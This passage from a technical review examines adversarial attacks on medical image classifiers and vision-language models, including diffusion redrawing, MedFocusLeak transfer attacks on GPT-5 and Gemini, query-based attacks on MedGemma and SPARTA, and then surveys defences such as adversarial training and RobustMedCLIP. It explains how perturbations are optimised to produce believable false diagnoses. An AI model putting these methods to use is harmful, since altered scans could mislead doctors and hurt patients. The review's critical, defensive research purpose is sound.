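| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
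| 15 findings, DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 15 findings, ResNet | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 15 findings, EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

For atelectasis, an attack succeeds if it puts the probability on the wrong side of 0.5. If it succeeded on every image, every radiograph with atelectasis would score below every radiograph without it, and AUC would be zero. The actual AUC values are between 0.39 and 0.56, so if they were calculated over all the images, the attack must have failed on many of them.

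The diffusion attack lowered AUC more than PGD in every row, but the PGD results are suspiciously weak. With full access to an undefended network, PGD should push AUC far below 0.5, yet it hardly affected two of the networks on atelectasis. That would make sense if Pal and colleagues had computed the PGD images on the DenseNet and transferred them to the other networks, though they do not describe the test that way. The table is therefore poor evidence that redrawing is a stronger attack than changing pixels directly.

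The redrawn images had an average SSIM of 0.91, compared with 0.81 for PGD and 0.52 for FGSM. They also lacked the grain that the other attacks left in the lungs.

Like the Moiré Attack experiment, this one lacks a control for the process that disguises the attack. Compressing a radiograph, adding noise and redrawing it can remove fine detail even with an ordinary, untrained prompt. AUC for the 15 findings falls to near 0.5, which is chance level, so lost detail could account for much of the fall. Redrawing the same radiographs with an untrained prompt would show how much the attack adds.

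### When the edit changes the right answer

An attack on a radiograph showing atelectasis (a collapsed lung) counts as successful if the classifier no longer reports it. But if the redrawn image shows a normal lung, the classifier is right about the image. This is a serious possibility with diffusion models because they can change what an image depicts. The attack rewards any prompt that makes the classifier report no atelectasis, including one that produces a chest without it. SSIM offers little protection, since removing a small opacity can have little effect on the average score.

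Pal and colleagues recognised the problem and asked a clinician to judge whether the redrawn images still supported the same diagnosis. The clinician's interpretation was unchanged for 95.9% of the atelectasis images but only 73.8% of the images from the 15-finding test. More than a quarter of the changed predictions in the second group could be correct readings of a changed image. Having 15 findings gives a reader more ways to change an interpretation, which may explain part of the difference.

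The study does not give the number of images. The percentages would fit samples as small as 49 and 42 images, so they could be quite imprecise. They also come from a single clinician. The study does not report how often that clinician changes an interpretation when shown the same unaltered radiograph twice, so some of the 26.2% may be ordinary inconsistency.

Research on everyday images offers a stricter way to count. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, generated new images instead of altering existing ones, so they could not assume that the correct label had stayed the same. They define an adversarial example as a realistic image $x$ for which

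$$f(x) \ne o(x)$$

where $f$ is the classifier's label and $o$ is the label that people give to that same image. In one test they generated handwritten digits that a network misread, and had five people label each one. The network had a mathematically guaranteed defence against small pixel changes, which does not cover newly generated images. The majority agreed with the intended digit for 88.8% of the images overall, but for only 57.3% of the images meant to show a 1. Without the human check, Song and colleagues would have counted every one of these images as a success.

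The same rule would be harder to apply to radiographs, because radiologists disagree about them more often than people disagree about digits. Several radiologists would need to label each altered image without seeing the original or the classifier's answer, and label unaltered images as well. An attack would count only if, according to those labels, the classifier got the original right and the altered image wrong.

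Making a classifier more robust would not help against forged images, because the false information is in the image itself. In the mammogram study by Zhou and colleagues, software inserted and removed tissue that looked cancerous. A model that reports cancer in an image with inserted tissue may be reading it correctly, even though the patient is healthy. The forged image can still lead to the wrong treatment.

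## Optimised attacks on medical vision-language models

To mislead a vision-language model, an attacker has to change a sequence of tokens instead of a few class probabilities. The model picks each token according to the image, the question and the tokens it has already written, so the probability of an answer $y$ with $M$ tokens is a product:

$$p(y \mid x, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{M} p(y_t \mid x, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

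An attacker with access to the model's gradients can change the image in small steps, as PGD does, to make a chosen false answer more probable. The first tokens matter most because the rest of the answer will usually agree with them. If a model asked about pneumonia gives "Yes" a probability of 0.52 as its first word and "No" 0.48, a tiny change to the image can make "No" the more probable answer.

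Someone who alters an image in advance may not know what a doctor will ask a vision-language model about it, whereas CheXNet always estimates probabilities for the same 14 diseases. Attackers also can't access the gradients of commercial models such as GPT-5, so they have to work on a substitute model or learn from the target model's replies.

### Attacking only the encoder

An attacker can ignore both the question and the language model by attacking the image encoder alone. The software looks for the perturbation that moves the encoder's output furthest from its output for the original image:

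$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} d\big(E(x+\delta),\, E(x)\big)$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $d$ is a distance, such as one minus the cosine similarity. The language model receives the image only through the encoder, so a large enough shift can spoil the answer to almost any question. The attacker gives up control over what the wrong answer will be.

*Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) describes an optimised attack on LLaVA-Med with the MedITok encoder, which represents an image as entries from a fixed list of codes. Only 1% of the answers were still correct under the attack. The model both missed disease and reported disease that was absent. Random noise with the same maximum change did no harm, although it altered 75% of the codes. A variant of the attack altered nearly all the codes but left 98% of the answers intact,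 because it moved the encoder's output only about half as far. The experiment used few images, but the random-noise control makes it good evidence that the direction of the change caused the errors.

### Transfer from open models

*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedFocusLeak, an attack on models that the attacker cannot inspect. The attack optimises the perturbation on four public versions of CLIP and relies on it transferring to the target model.

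GPT-4 writes a false but plausible finding by changing a few words in a true one, such as "left" to "right" or "mild" to "moderate". The attack turns this text into a target image. Another program outlines the region that matters for the diagnosis, and the attack alters only square patches outside it, by up to 16 grey levels. It adjusts the patches until CLIP's encoders produce similar outputs for the radiograph and the target image. This can work because the encoders mix information between patches, so a change in a corner of the image can affect how they represent the lung.

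The attack also tries to draw the model's attention (the weights that determine how much each image patch influences the text) away from the lesion. It does this by minimising

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \log A_{\text{lesion}} - \log A_{\text{background}}$$

where each $A$ is the total attention on a region. If the lesion gets 60% of the attention and the background 40%, this equals 0.41. If the shares change to 30% and 70%, it falls to −0.85.

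According to Ghosh and colleagues, the attention weights come from the part of a model where image and text tokens interact. CLIP has no such part, because it processes images and text separately, so it is unclear which model supplied the weights. Outsiders also cannot check whether attention moved inside GPT-5 or Gemini. Removing the attention term lowered the attack's score on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.46 to 0.27, on the study's scale from 0 to 1, so the term evidently helps, whatever the mechanism.

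The main experiment used 1,000 images from MIMIC-CXR and two other collections. Ghosh and colleagues compared MedFocusLeak with five earlier transfer attacks: AttackVLM, Attack-Bard, AnyAttack, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. For each model, the table gives the average score of the best of these five, then the scores of MedFocusLeak.

| Model (year) | Best earlier attack | MedFocusLeak | X-ray | CT | MRI | Mammogram | Skin | Ultrasound |
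|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B (2024) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (2025) | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision (2024) | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| MedVLM-R1 (2025) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
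| GPT-5 (2025) | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Ghosh and colleagues label the ultrasound results for GPT-5 and BioMedLlama-Vision "predicted" without explaining the term. If those results are estimates, both models' overall scores partly depend on estimates, because each score is the average across the six types of image.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason resist the attack better, citing MedVLM-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models also differ from the others in their encoders and training data, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

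### What a score of 0.48 means

The GPT-5 score measures how much the model's answers changed under attack, so it does not mean a 48% chance of a wrong diagnosis. GPT-4 compared GPT-5's answers to the attacked and original images and rated the difference from 0 to 1. Its instructions reserve 0.9 to 1.0 for a plausible change in a critical detail and 0.7 to 0.8 for a less critical one. A rating of 0.4 to 0.6 means that the change is minor or may be simple rephrasing, and 0.2 to 0.3 means that no important detail changed.

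A perturbation with no effect would therefore score about 0.2 to 0.3, and perhaps more if the model worded its answer differently the second time. Ghosh and colleagues fixed the randomness settings where they could but do not report scores for a second run on the unaltered images, which would show how much of the 0.48 comes from the attack. When they lowered the budget to 4 grey levels, MedVLM-R1 scored 0.25, within the range expected for an unchanged diagnosis.

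It is also unclear whether an average of 0.48 reflects many ambiguous changes or a smaller number of serious ones. For example, the average would be 0.48 if 35% of the answers scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.25.

The rating instructions also give subtle attacks higher scores. An answer that mistakes a chest radiograph for another kind of scan scores near zero, because Ghosh and colleagues want the false answer to be believable. FOA-Attack scored only 0.07 on GPT-5, below the score for no meaningful change. It may have made GPT-5 refuse to answer, or disrupted the answers so badly that they no longer described the right kind of scan. The comparison therefore shows that MedFocusLeak is better at producing believable changes, but not that it causes more errors.

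The judge received the two answers but not the true findings. If GPT-5 missed an effusion in the original radiograph and reported it in the attacked one, the attack would get a high score for correcting the mistake. Ghosh and colleagues had the true findings for all 1,000 images, so they could have counted correct and incorrect answers before and after the attack.

### Can doctors see the change?

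Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, rated images from three attacks on scales from 1 to 5, with 30 images of each type per attack. For clinical harm in the text, MedFocusLeak averaged 3.94, FOA-Attack 3.3 and M-Attack 3.1. For image quality, MedFocusLeak averaged 3.5, M-Attack 3.1 and FOA-Attack 1.5. The interns' overall rating, which combined harm and stealth, averaged 3.75 for MedFocusLeak, 3.2 for M-Attack and 2.8 for FOA-Attack.

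Ghosh and colleagues describe the perturbations as imperceptible, but the interns' ratings contradict this. Their average image quality rating was 3.5, on a scale where 5 means indistinguishable from the original and 3 means that the perturbation is noticeable but the image is still readable. Visible changes are to be expected with a budget of 16 grey levels, since Bortsova and colleagues saw changes on radiographs at 2.6. The attack also puts its changes in the background, where a radiograph often has little detail to mask them.

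The study's other evidence is an average similarity of 0.85 according to Med-CLIP, a medical matching model. The attack is designed to change the output of CLIP encoders, so it may lower Med-CLIP's similarity score even when a person sees no difference. The score would stay high for a visible pattern that barely affects the encoder. Ghosh and colleagues also combine similarity and attack score into a single number, which they define as a geometric mean. For GPT-5 that would be 0.64, but the main results give 0.40, roughly the product of the two scores.

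### A case study on 100 chest radiographs

In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the background. They argue that changes to the background transfer poorly between models because different models rely on different parts of an image, and that an attack should concentrate on the parts an accurate caption describes.

They supported this with everyday photographs. For each pair of models, they marked the fifth of the image most important to each model and divided the shared area by the total area marked. Two randomly chosen fifths would score about 0.11. LLaVA, a general vision-language model, and one CLIP encoder scored 0.112, no better than chance. A map that combines CLIP with a caption agreed better with LLaVA, at 0.223, but still missed much of the area important to LLaVA.

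The attack distributes its changes according to this map. A pixel's limit is

$$\varepsilon_{ij} = 0.2\,\varepsilon + 0.8\,\varepsilon\,\frac{m_{ij}}{\bar m}$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the pixel's relevance to the caption and $\bar m$ is the average relevance. Zhang, Bai and colleagues report a budget of 8 out of 255, but in this formula ε is the average limit, not the largest. A pixel with three times the average relevance may change by 1.6 + 19.2, or about 21 grey levels. Its budget is therefore not comparable with the 8 grey levels of an ordinary PGD attack.

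The medical case study used 100 chest radiographs, evenly divided between normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity. The images were attacked without using GPT-4.1 (2025), which was then asked to choose one of the four labels. The reported success rate was 61%, counting a misdiagnosis as a success.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues do not report GPT-4.1's accuracy before the attack, which is needed to interpret the 61% rate. If they counted every wrong label on an attacked image, GPT-4.1 was still right on 39%, and some of the 61 errors may have predated the attack. A model that guessed among four labels would be wrong on 75%. Elsewhere in the study, they define a successful classification attack as one that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. If they used that definition here and divided by all 100 images, GPT-4.1 must have been at least 61% accurate before the attack, and the attack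 would be very effective.

In the example published by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, the label changes from lung opacity to COVID-19, and both answers give a detailed description with high confidence. The labels overlap because COVID-19 causes lung opacities, and the researchers acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart. A change from "COVID-19" to "normal" would be a more serious failure than a change between these two labels. A breakdown of the 61 errors would show which kind was more common.

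The larger tests used everyday photographs. With several surrogate models, the attack successfully changed the captions of 80.0% of images for GPT-4o (2024) and 81.7% for GPT-5.4 (2026), as judged by a model. The newer general-purpose model was therefore no more resistant in this test, but nobody seems to have repeated it on radiographs.

The disagreement over the background remains open. MedFocusLeak allows strong changes to the background and aims them at producing a specific false finding, while the earlier attacks that Zhang, Bai and colleagues criticise only try to disturb the encoder. A chest radiograph also has no clear boundary between lesion and background, since a doctor has to check the whole chest before calling it normal. Settling the question would require testing both kinds of attack on the same radiographs and models, with the same limit on changes to every pixel.

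### Learning from repeated queries

An attacker who can send a model many versions of an image can estimate its gradient without seeing its internals. Let $S(x)$ be the score of the correct answer minus the score of the best wrong answer. The attacker adds a faint pattern $u$ to the image, then subtracts it instead, and compares the results:

$$\text{slope along } u \approx \frac{S(x+\mu u) - S(x-\mu u)}{2\mu}$$

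Here μ sets the strength of the pattern. If the slope is positive, subtracting the pattern should bring the model closer to a mistake. This method, called zero-order optimisation, needs two queries per pattern, so testing each pixel separately would take about 100,000 queries for one 224 × 224 greyscale image. Using low-frequency patterns takes far fewer queries. A full round over the 256 coarsest wave patterns (a 16 × 16 set) needs only 512, and an attacker can also sample random mixtures of them.

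*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, applied this approach to MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B and the general model Qwen3-VL 4B. The questions came from MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark, and covered radiology, pathology, electrocardiograms and other types of image. The models could only choose from a fixed list of answers. The attack changed more than 40% of the initially correct answers.

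Counting only initially correct answers prevents existing mistakes from inflating the rate. But some correct answers on a hard multiple-choice test are lucky guesses, and a model that scores two options almost equally may switch between them after any small change to the image. Testing random low-frequency patterns of the same strength would show how many answers change without a search.

The attack worked better when it could change colours than when it could change only brightness. For radiographs, the brightness-only results are the relevant ones, because radiographs are grey and a coloured tint would be an obvious sign of tampering.

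### Why access to scores limits the claim

The attack on MedGemma used the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. Suppose option A has a probability of 0.41 and option B has 0.39. If a pattern moves these to 0.405 and 0.395, the attacker knows the search is moving in the right direction. An attacker who saw only the answer "A" would see no change. CoDA's search through display settings used a matching model's similarity scores for the same reason.

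*Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that such scores are "rarely available in practice". A hospital system that returns only a written report gives an attacker much less information than was available in the experiment. A company can also limit queries or notice hundreds of nearly identical images. The result of over 40% therefore applies to services that expose token scores and restrict the model to fixed options, and does not apply directly to an ordinary chatbot.

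Withholding scores may not stop an attacker, though. Zhang, Ding and colleagues guided an attack by asking a model to state its confidence in words. They demonstrated this on general-purpose models that take images as input, among other systems. Medical models could plausibly leak information in the same way, but this needs testing because a model's stated confidence in a diagnosis may be a poor guide to its token scores.

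MedGemma is an unusual target for a black-box test because Google has released its weights, so anyone attacking a known copy could use the gradient directly. The experiment is more useful as an indication of what could happen to a private system that exposes its scores.

### One perturbation for many questions

A perturbation that changes a model's answer to one question about an image may not mislead it on another. Suppose a radiograph shows an effusion. To mislead the model consistently, the same perturbation has to change the answer to "Is there an effusion?" from yes to no and the answer to "Is the pleural space clear?" from no to yes. A perturbation that only makes the model more likely to say "no" would mislead it only on the first question.

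*Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens* (2024) describes two earlier ways to make one attack on a general model work across different questions. The attacker can optimise the image over several questions at once, or use an adjustable prompt that covers wordings similar to a given question.

Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *SPARTA*, developed the adjustable-prompt idea for medical models. Their attack changes the strengths of the image's frequencies instead of changing pixels one by one. It sets the image and the text against each other, which can be written in simplified form as

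$$\max_{\delta}\ \min_{c}\ L\big(f(x_\delta,\, c,\, q),\, y\big)$$

where $x_\delta$ is the altered image, $c$ is a piece of adjustable text that accompanies the question $q$, and $y$ is the correct answer. The software adjusts the text to help the model answer correctly, then adjusts the image to make it fail despite that help. A perturbation that survives the most helpful text has a better chance of surviving a doctor's wording too. The adjustable text consists of numbers, not real words, so it can cover variations that nobody would type.

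Across three medical vision-language models and four sets of questions, the attack succeeded 67% of the time on average, a modest improvement on the baseline attack's 62%. The baseline result is arguably more worrying, because a simpler attack already worked across questions in most cases. In his doctoral thesis, *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Medical Imaging Models*, Hanif (2025) also emphasises that a single perturbation can affect answers to many different prompts.

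The optimisation needs gradients, so the 67% applies to an attacker with much more access than MedFocusLeak assumes. The figure is also an average over four collections of medical questions, so it is weak evidence about chest radiographs in particular.

### Does report text steady an image model?

Doctors rarely interpret an image without other information, so a model that also reads clinical text might be harder to mislead. Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, tested this with 3,999 cases from Indiana University, each with a frontal and a lateral chest radiograph and a written report. The models were classifiers rather than chatbots, and labelled each case normal or abnormal.

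They combined an image network and a text network in three ways. Early fusion joins the two networks' activations. Late fusion trains a final layer to weigh the networks' separate predictions. The ensemble adds those predictions. The table gives F1 scores in percent, with attacks of about 8 and 51 grey levels on the images. It also gives the attacked network's score on its own where the study reports one.

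| Attack | Attacked network alone | Early fusion | Late fusion | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 94.9 | 93.7 | 91.9 |
| FGSM, 8 levels | 49.3 (image) | 93.7 | 93.3 | 84.5 |
| PGD, 8 levels | 0.0 (image) | 90.5 | 92.3 | 14.7 |
| PGD, 51 levels | 0.0 (image) | 18.7 | 83.5 | 4.0 |
| Synonyms in the text | 37.3 (text) | 49.6 | 33.0 | 57.2 |
| Half the words deleted | 81.1 (text) | 79.9 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
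| PGD, 8 levels, and synonyms | not given | 12.5 | 31.3 | 0.7 |

Late fusion appears to protect the model against PGD. The attack reduces the image network's F1 score to zero, but the combined model still scores 92.3. Mozhegova and colleagues conclude that combining images and text can make a model more robust.

The text, however, contained the radiologist's findings and impression. If the report says "no acute disease", a model can label the case normal without using the radiograph. The late-fusion model seems to have relied almost entirely on this text. When synonyms misled the text network, the combined model scored 33.0 and the text network alone scored 37.3, so the two unaltered radiographs did not help the combined model recover. In the ensemble, where training cannot give either network precedence, an attack on the images alone ruined the result.

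Report text could help check whether a finished report matches its image, but it cannot make a model more robust when the model reads a new radiograph before a radiologist has written anything. Usually, only the reason for the examination, such as chest pain, is available at that point. Mozhegova and colleagues also included this information but did not test it without the findings and impression.

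The text attacks were also crude. One altered report contains the phrase "Pleural infinite are unmortgaged", apparently from a statement that the pleural spaces were clear. A person would notice this immediately, so the result shows how much the model depends on the text, not how easily someone could secretly alter a report.

The F1 scores also have a high baseline. About 64% of the cases were abnormal, so a program that always answered "abnormal" would score 78% if that was the positive label. The models scored about 80% after half the words were deleted, so they may have learned little from the remaining words.

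### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The studies give their attackers different access and count different things:

| Attack and target | Attacker's access | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocusLeak on GPT-5 | surrogates only | rated difference between the answers before and after | 0.48 |
| Grounding-driven attack on GPT-4.1 | surrogate only | misdiagnoses among 100 radiographs | 61% |
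| Query attack on MedGemma and Qwen3-VL | token scores | initially correct answers that changed | over 40% |
| SPARTA on three medical models | gradients | average success across varied questions | 67% |

The pneumonia example in the first section gave several success rates for the same ten images. Ratings and total errors widen the range further. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model labels 60 of 100 radiographs correctly. After an attack, 27 of those 60 labels are wrong. Of the 40 that were wrong originally, 5 become right, 15 change to a different wrong label and 20 stay the same. The same attack then has all of these results:

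| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct labels that became wrong, out of all 100 images | 27% |
| Correct labels that became wrong, out of the 60 correct ones | 45% |
| Labels that changed | 47% |
| Average rating, with 0.9 for a changed label and 0.25 for an unchanged one | 0.56 |
| Wrong labels after the attack | 62% |

Without an attack, the first three figures would be zero, the average rating would be 0.25, and 40% of the labels would be wrong. A 61% success rate in one study can therefore reflect a weaker attack than a 45% rate in another.

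A model that ignores the image can also have a low attack success rate. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, one of the eight open-weight systems answered "yes" to 2,548 yes-or-no questions whatever the image showed. Four other systems used the image but kept about half of their correct answers when the researchers replaced the radiograph with one that had the opposite label. For those four, an attack that changed half of the initially correct answers would have about as much effect as replacing the radiograph.

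## Which defences work, and at what cost

To judge a defence, we need the model's accuracy both on clean images and under attack, because a defence that made the model ignore the image would stop every attack but leave the model useless. We also need to know whether the attacker took the defence into account.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack a network while it is still learning and train it on the attacked images. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, give the standard formula, here with a limit on each pixel:

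$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the perturbation that most increases the loss with the weights fixed. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

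Adversarial training runs PGD on a small batch of images, updates the model's weights on the perturbed images, and then repeats the process with the next batch. It has to compute new perturbations each time because the old ones were fitted to the old weights. With ten PGD steps, training takes roughly ten times as much computation as usual, according to *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026).

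The linear classifier from earlier sections shows why this helps. The worst perturbation lowers the score of the correct answer by $\varepsilon\sum_k|w_k|$. With 50,176 weights of 0.00001 and a budget of 4 grey levels, that is about 2.0. Training can reduce this drop only by making the weights smaller, so the classifier relies on fewer, stronger clues. This makes it harder to attack, but it may lose accuracy if the weak clues were useful.

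### The 2020 comparison on chest radiographs

In *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, an early test on radiographs, Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020) trained a DenseNet-121 on six CheXpert labels, using both clean images and adversarial images perturbed by up to 4 grey levels. Clean images had 60% of the weight in the loss. The model's average AUC on clean images was 0.876, almost the same as an ordinary DenseNet-121's 0.878. In white-box tests, its average AUC was 0.807 under PGD and 0.858 under FGSM.

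The paper also reports an AUC of 0.027 for the undefended network under PGD, but that attack had a budget of 0.3, about 19 times that of the attack on the defended network. The difference between the two results therefore doesn't measure the defence's effect.

As the maximum perturbation size grew, the AUC of the adversarially trained network dropped sharply, which Rao and colleagues attribute to perturbations unlike those in training. Protecting a network across a range of perturbation sizes is still an open problem. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports results for networks trained on a mixture of clean images and images perturbed by several different amounts. In one of its tests on small everyday photographs, accuracy was 92% without an attack, 67% with perturbations of up to 4 grey levels and 43% with perturbations of up to 8.

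### What the network gives up

Mouton and colleagues tested whether the weak clues are useful in medical images. They took correctly classified images, chose a new label for each at random, and used PGD to change the image by up to 4 grey levels until a network gave it that label. They then trained a second network on the changed images and new labels. The labels would look random to a radiologist, so the second network could learn only from the faint patterns the attack had added.

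The second network still detected pneumonia in unaltered radiographs, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The faint patterns therefore contain information about the diagnosis, at least within this collection, although people cannot interpret them.

Adversarial training makes a network rely less on such patterns. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the adversarially trained networks on clean images and under AutoAttack with a budget of 4 grey levels. AutoAttack is a set of attacks that is usually harder to withstand than PGD alone. Ordinary networks scored close to zero under the same attack.

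| Images | Clean | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| Abdominal CT slices | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.8% | 64.8% |
| Retinal OCT | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| Tissue slides | 76.1% | 57.5% |

The defence lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points, depending on the collection. On tissue slides, an ordinary network scored 88.6%. The images were only 32 × 32 pixels, which probably makes the defence look more effective than it would on larger images, because the attacker had 1,024 pixels to alter instead of the 50,176 in a typical model's input.

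Adversarial training also helped with ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur and compression on most of the collections. On retinal OCT, average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 27.7% to 60.9%. The exception was chest radiographs, where the adversarially trained network did not have the best accuracy on corrupted images. This limit matters because most of the fixed patterns in this report are closer to ordinary corruptions than to PGD noise.

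Adversarial training can also teach a classifier mistakes if the attack changes the anatomy. Pal and colleagues retrained their classifier on radiographs redrawn by a diffusion model and kept the original labels. Judging from the clinician's readings described earlier, some of those images may no longer show the labelled disease, so the classifier would learn to report findings that are not there.

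### Adversarial training for models that answer in text

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 overview, describes two ways to apply adversarial training to CLIP-style models. Fine-tuning updates the image encoder but can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Prompt tuning takes less compute because it leaves the encoder unchanged and learns only a text prompt that keeps the correct caption closest to the attacked image.

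In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) trained whole vision-language models to answer questions about medical images. In the first stage, PGD altered each image to make the reference answer less likely, and the model learned to give that answer anyway. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. In this stage, PGD altered the image to lower the ratings.

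An ordinarily trained model answered 95% of questions correctly on clean images and about 25% under PGD. The defence raised accuracy under PGD to 84.45%. The questions covered eight types of image, and only 9% concerned X-rays.

In the second stage, the ratings measure the quality of the model's reasoning regardless of whether the final answer is right. The attack therefore searches for images that make the reasoning worse, whether or not they change the diagnosis. Pramana and colleagues found that models trained to reason withstood attacks better than models trained only to answer, but the protection of the answer itself may come mainly from the first stage.

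### Training on corrupted images

Developers can also train a model on the artefacts they expect. Kuo and colleagues raised their classifier's AUC on phone photographs this way. However, training on one corruption may not help against another, and can make the model more vulnerable to it. Yin and colleagues found that training on noise made networks worse at recognising foggy images.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues combined training on attacked images with training on changes in contrast. In simplified form, their loss for each image is

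$$L\big(f(x+\delta^*),\, y\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x),\, f(g(x)),\, f(x+\delta^*)\big)$$

where $\delta^*$ is the perturbation found by PGD and $g(x)$ is the image with changed contrast. The term $D$ measures how far the network's predictions for the three versions differ, and λ sets its importance.

The test used radiographs labelled COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. Adversarial training alone gave the best accuracy against strong attacks, 3 to 5 points above the combined method, and did not reduce accuracy on clean images. But it did not protect the network against higher contrast, which made its probabilities much less reliable. Only the combined method handled both strong attacks and higher contrast well. The test used the same type of contrast change as training, so the result does not show that the method would cope with a checkerboard or a grating.

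On mammograms, even the standard network stayed above 50% accuracy up to a budget of 5. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suspect that high-resolution images are harder to attack. If the budgets are Euclidean distances, as they appear to be, a simpler explanation would be that the same budget allows less change per pixel in a larger image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a distance of 5 spread evenly over a 1,024 × 1,024 mammogram changes each pixel by about 1.2 grey levels, compared with 5.7 on a 225 × 225 radiograph.

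### RobustMedCLIP

Retraining a large model is expensive, so Imam and colleagues adjusted only a small part of BiomedCLIP to make RobustMedCLIP (2025). They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a large weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + AB$$

A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights. If $A$ is 768 × 16 and $B$ is 16 × 768, training sets only 24,576 numbers. Across the whole model, Imam and colleagues trained about 1% of the parameters.

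Imam and colleagues tuned RobustMedCLIP on 10% of the clean training images from several types of scan. They used corrupted images, from their own benchmark MediMeta-C and the older MedMNIST-C, only for testing. The table gives the percentage of chest radiographs labelled correctly.

| Corruption | MediMeta-C: before | MediMeta-C: after | MedMNIST-C: before | MedMNIST-C: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
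| None | 37.5 | 60.9 | 52.6 | 87.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 37.5 | 43.0 | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| Motion blur | 37.5 | 59.1 | 38.5 | 79.3 |
| Contrast | 38.3 | 47.4 | 42.6 | 73.5 |
| Pixelation | 39.8 | 46.5 | 38.0 | 70.0 |
| Average of all seven | 38.0 | 50.8 | 41.2 | 68.0 |

Before tuning, BiomedCLIP gave every MediMeta-C radiograph the same label, so much of the gain from tuning comes from learning the task. The tuned model lost an average of 10 points under corruption but still did better than the untuned one.

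Tuning on clean images evidently did not make the model robust to noise. On MedMNIST-C, noise reduced the tuned model's accuracy from 87.0% to 40.8%, close to the 37.5% it would score by calling every radiograph normal. If it still labelled all 234 normal radiographs correctly, it found only about 21 of the 390 pneumonia cases.

The adaptation also made some other results worse. On the retinal photographs in MedMNIST-C, it reduced average accuracy under corruption from 21.5% to 14.1%, while the original CLIP scored 35.5%.

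### Perceive and Calibrate

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perceive and Calibrate*, correct a model's representation of a degraded image without retraining the model. They collected 100 pairs of clean images and artificially degraded copies, and recorded how the model's image encoder represented each image. For each known type of degradation, they calculated the direction from the encoder's representations of the degraded images to those of the clean ones.

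The software compares each new image's representation with the stored examples at each layer of the encoder, then combines the layers' results by vote to identify any fault. If the result is "normal", the software leaves the image unchanged. Otherwise, it moves the representation a small step in the stored direction. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B (2025) on questions with fixed answers.

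| Fault | Clean image | Degraded image | Degraded image, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, patient movement | 88.9% | 80.6% | 87.5% |
| MRI, patient movement | 77.1% | 70.5% | 75.4% |
| MRI, aliasing | 77.1% | 54.1% | 60.3% |
| MRI, banding | 77.1% | 75.4% | 77.0% |
| CT, too few views | 73.5% | 59.9% | 63.1% |
| CT, low dose | 73.5% | 65.9% | 67.9% |

The correction recovered almost all of the loss on X-rays, but the percentages suggest that the test had only 72 questions. If so, the correction gained five answers. Banding in MRI and missing views in CT both produce regular stripes, so they most resemble the gratings described earlier. The correction removed nearly all of the small loss from banding, but only about a quarter of the large loss from missing views.

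Choosing a different model may help more. In a similar test by Xu and colleagues, uncorrected CT stripes lowered Qwen's accuracy by 13 points but GPT-5-Mini's by only 1.4, from 79.6% to 78.2%.

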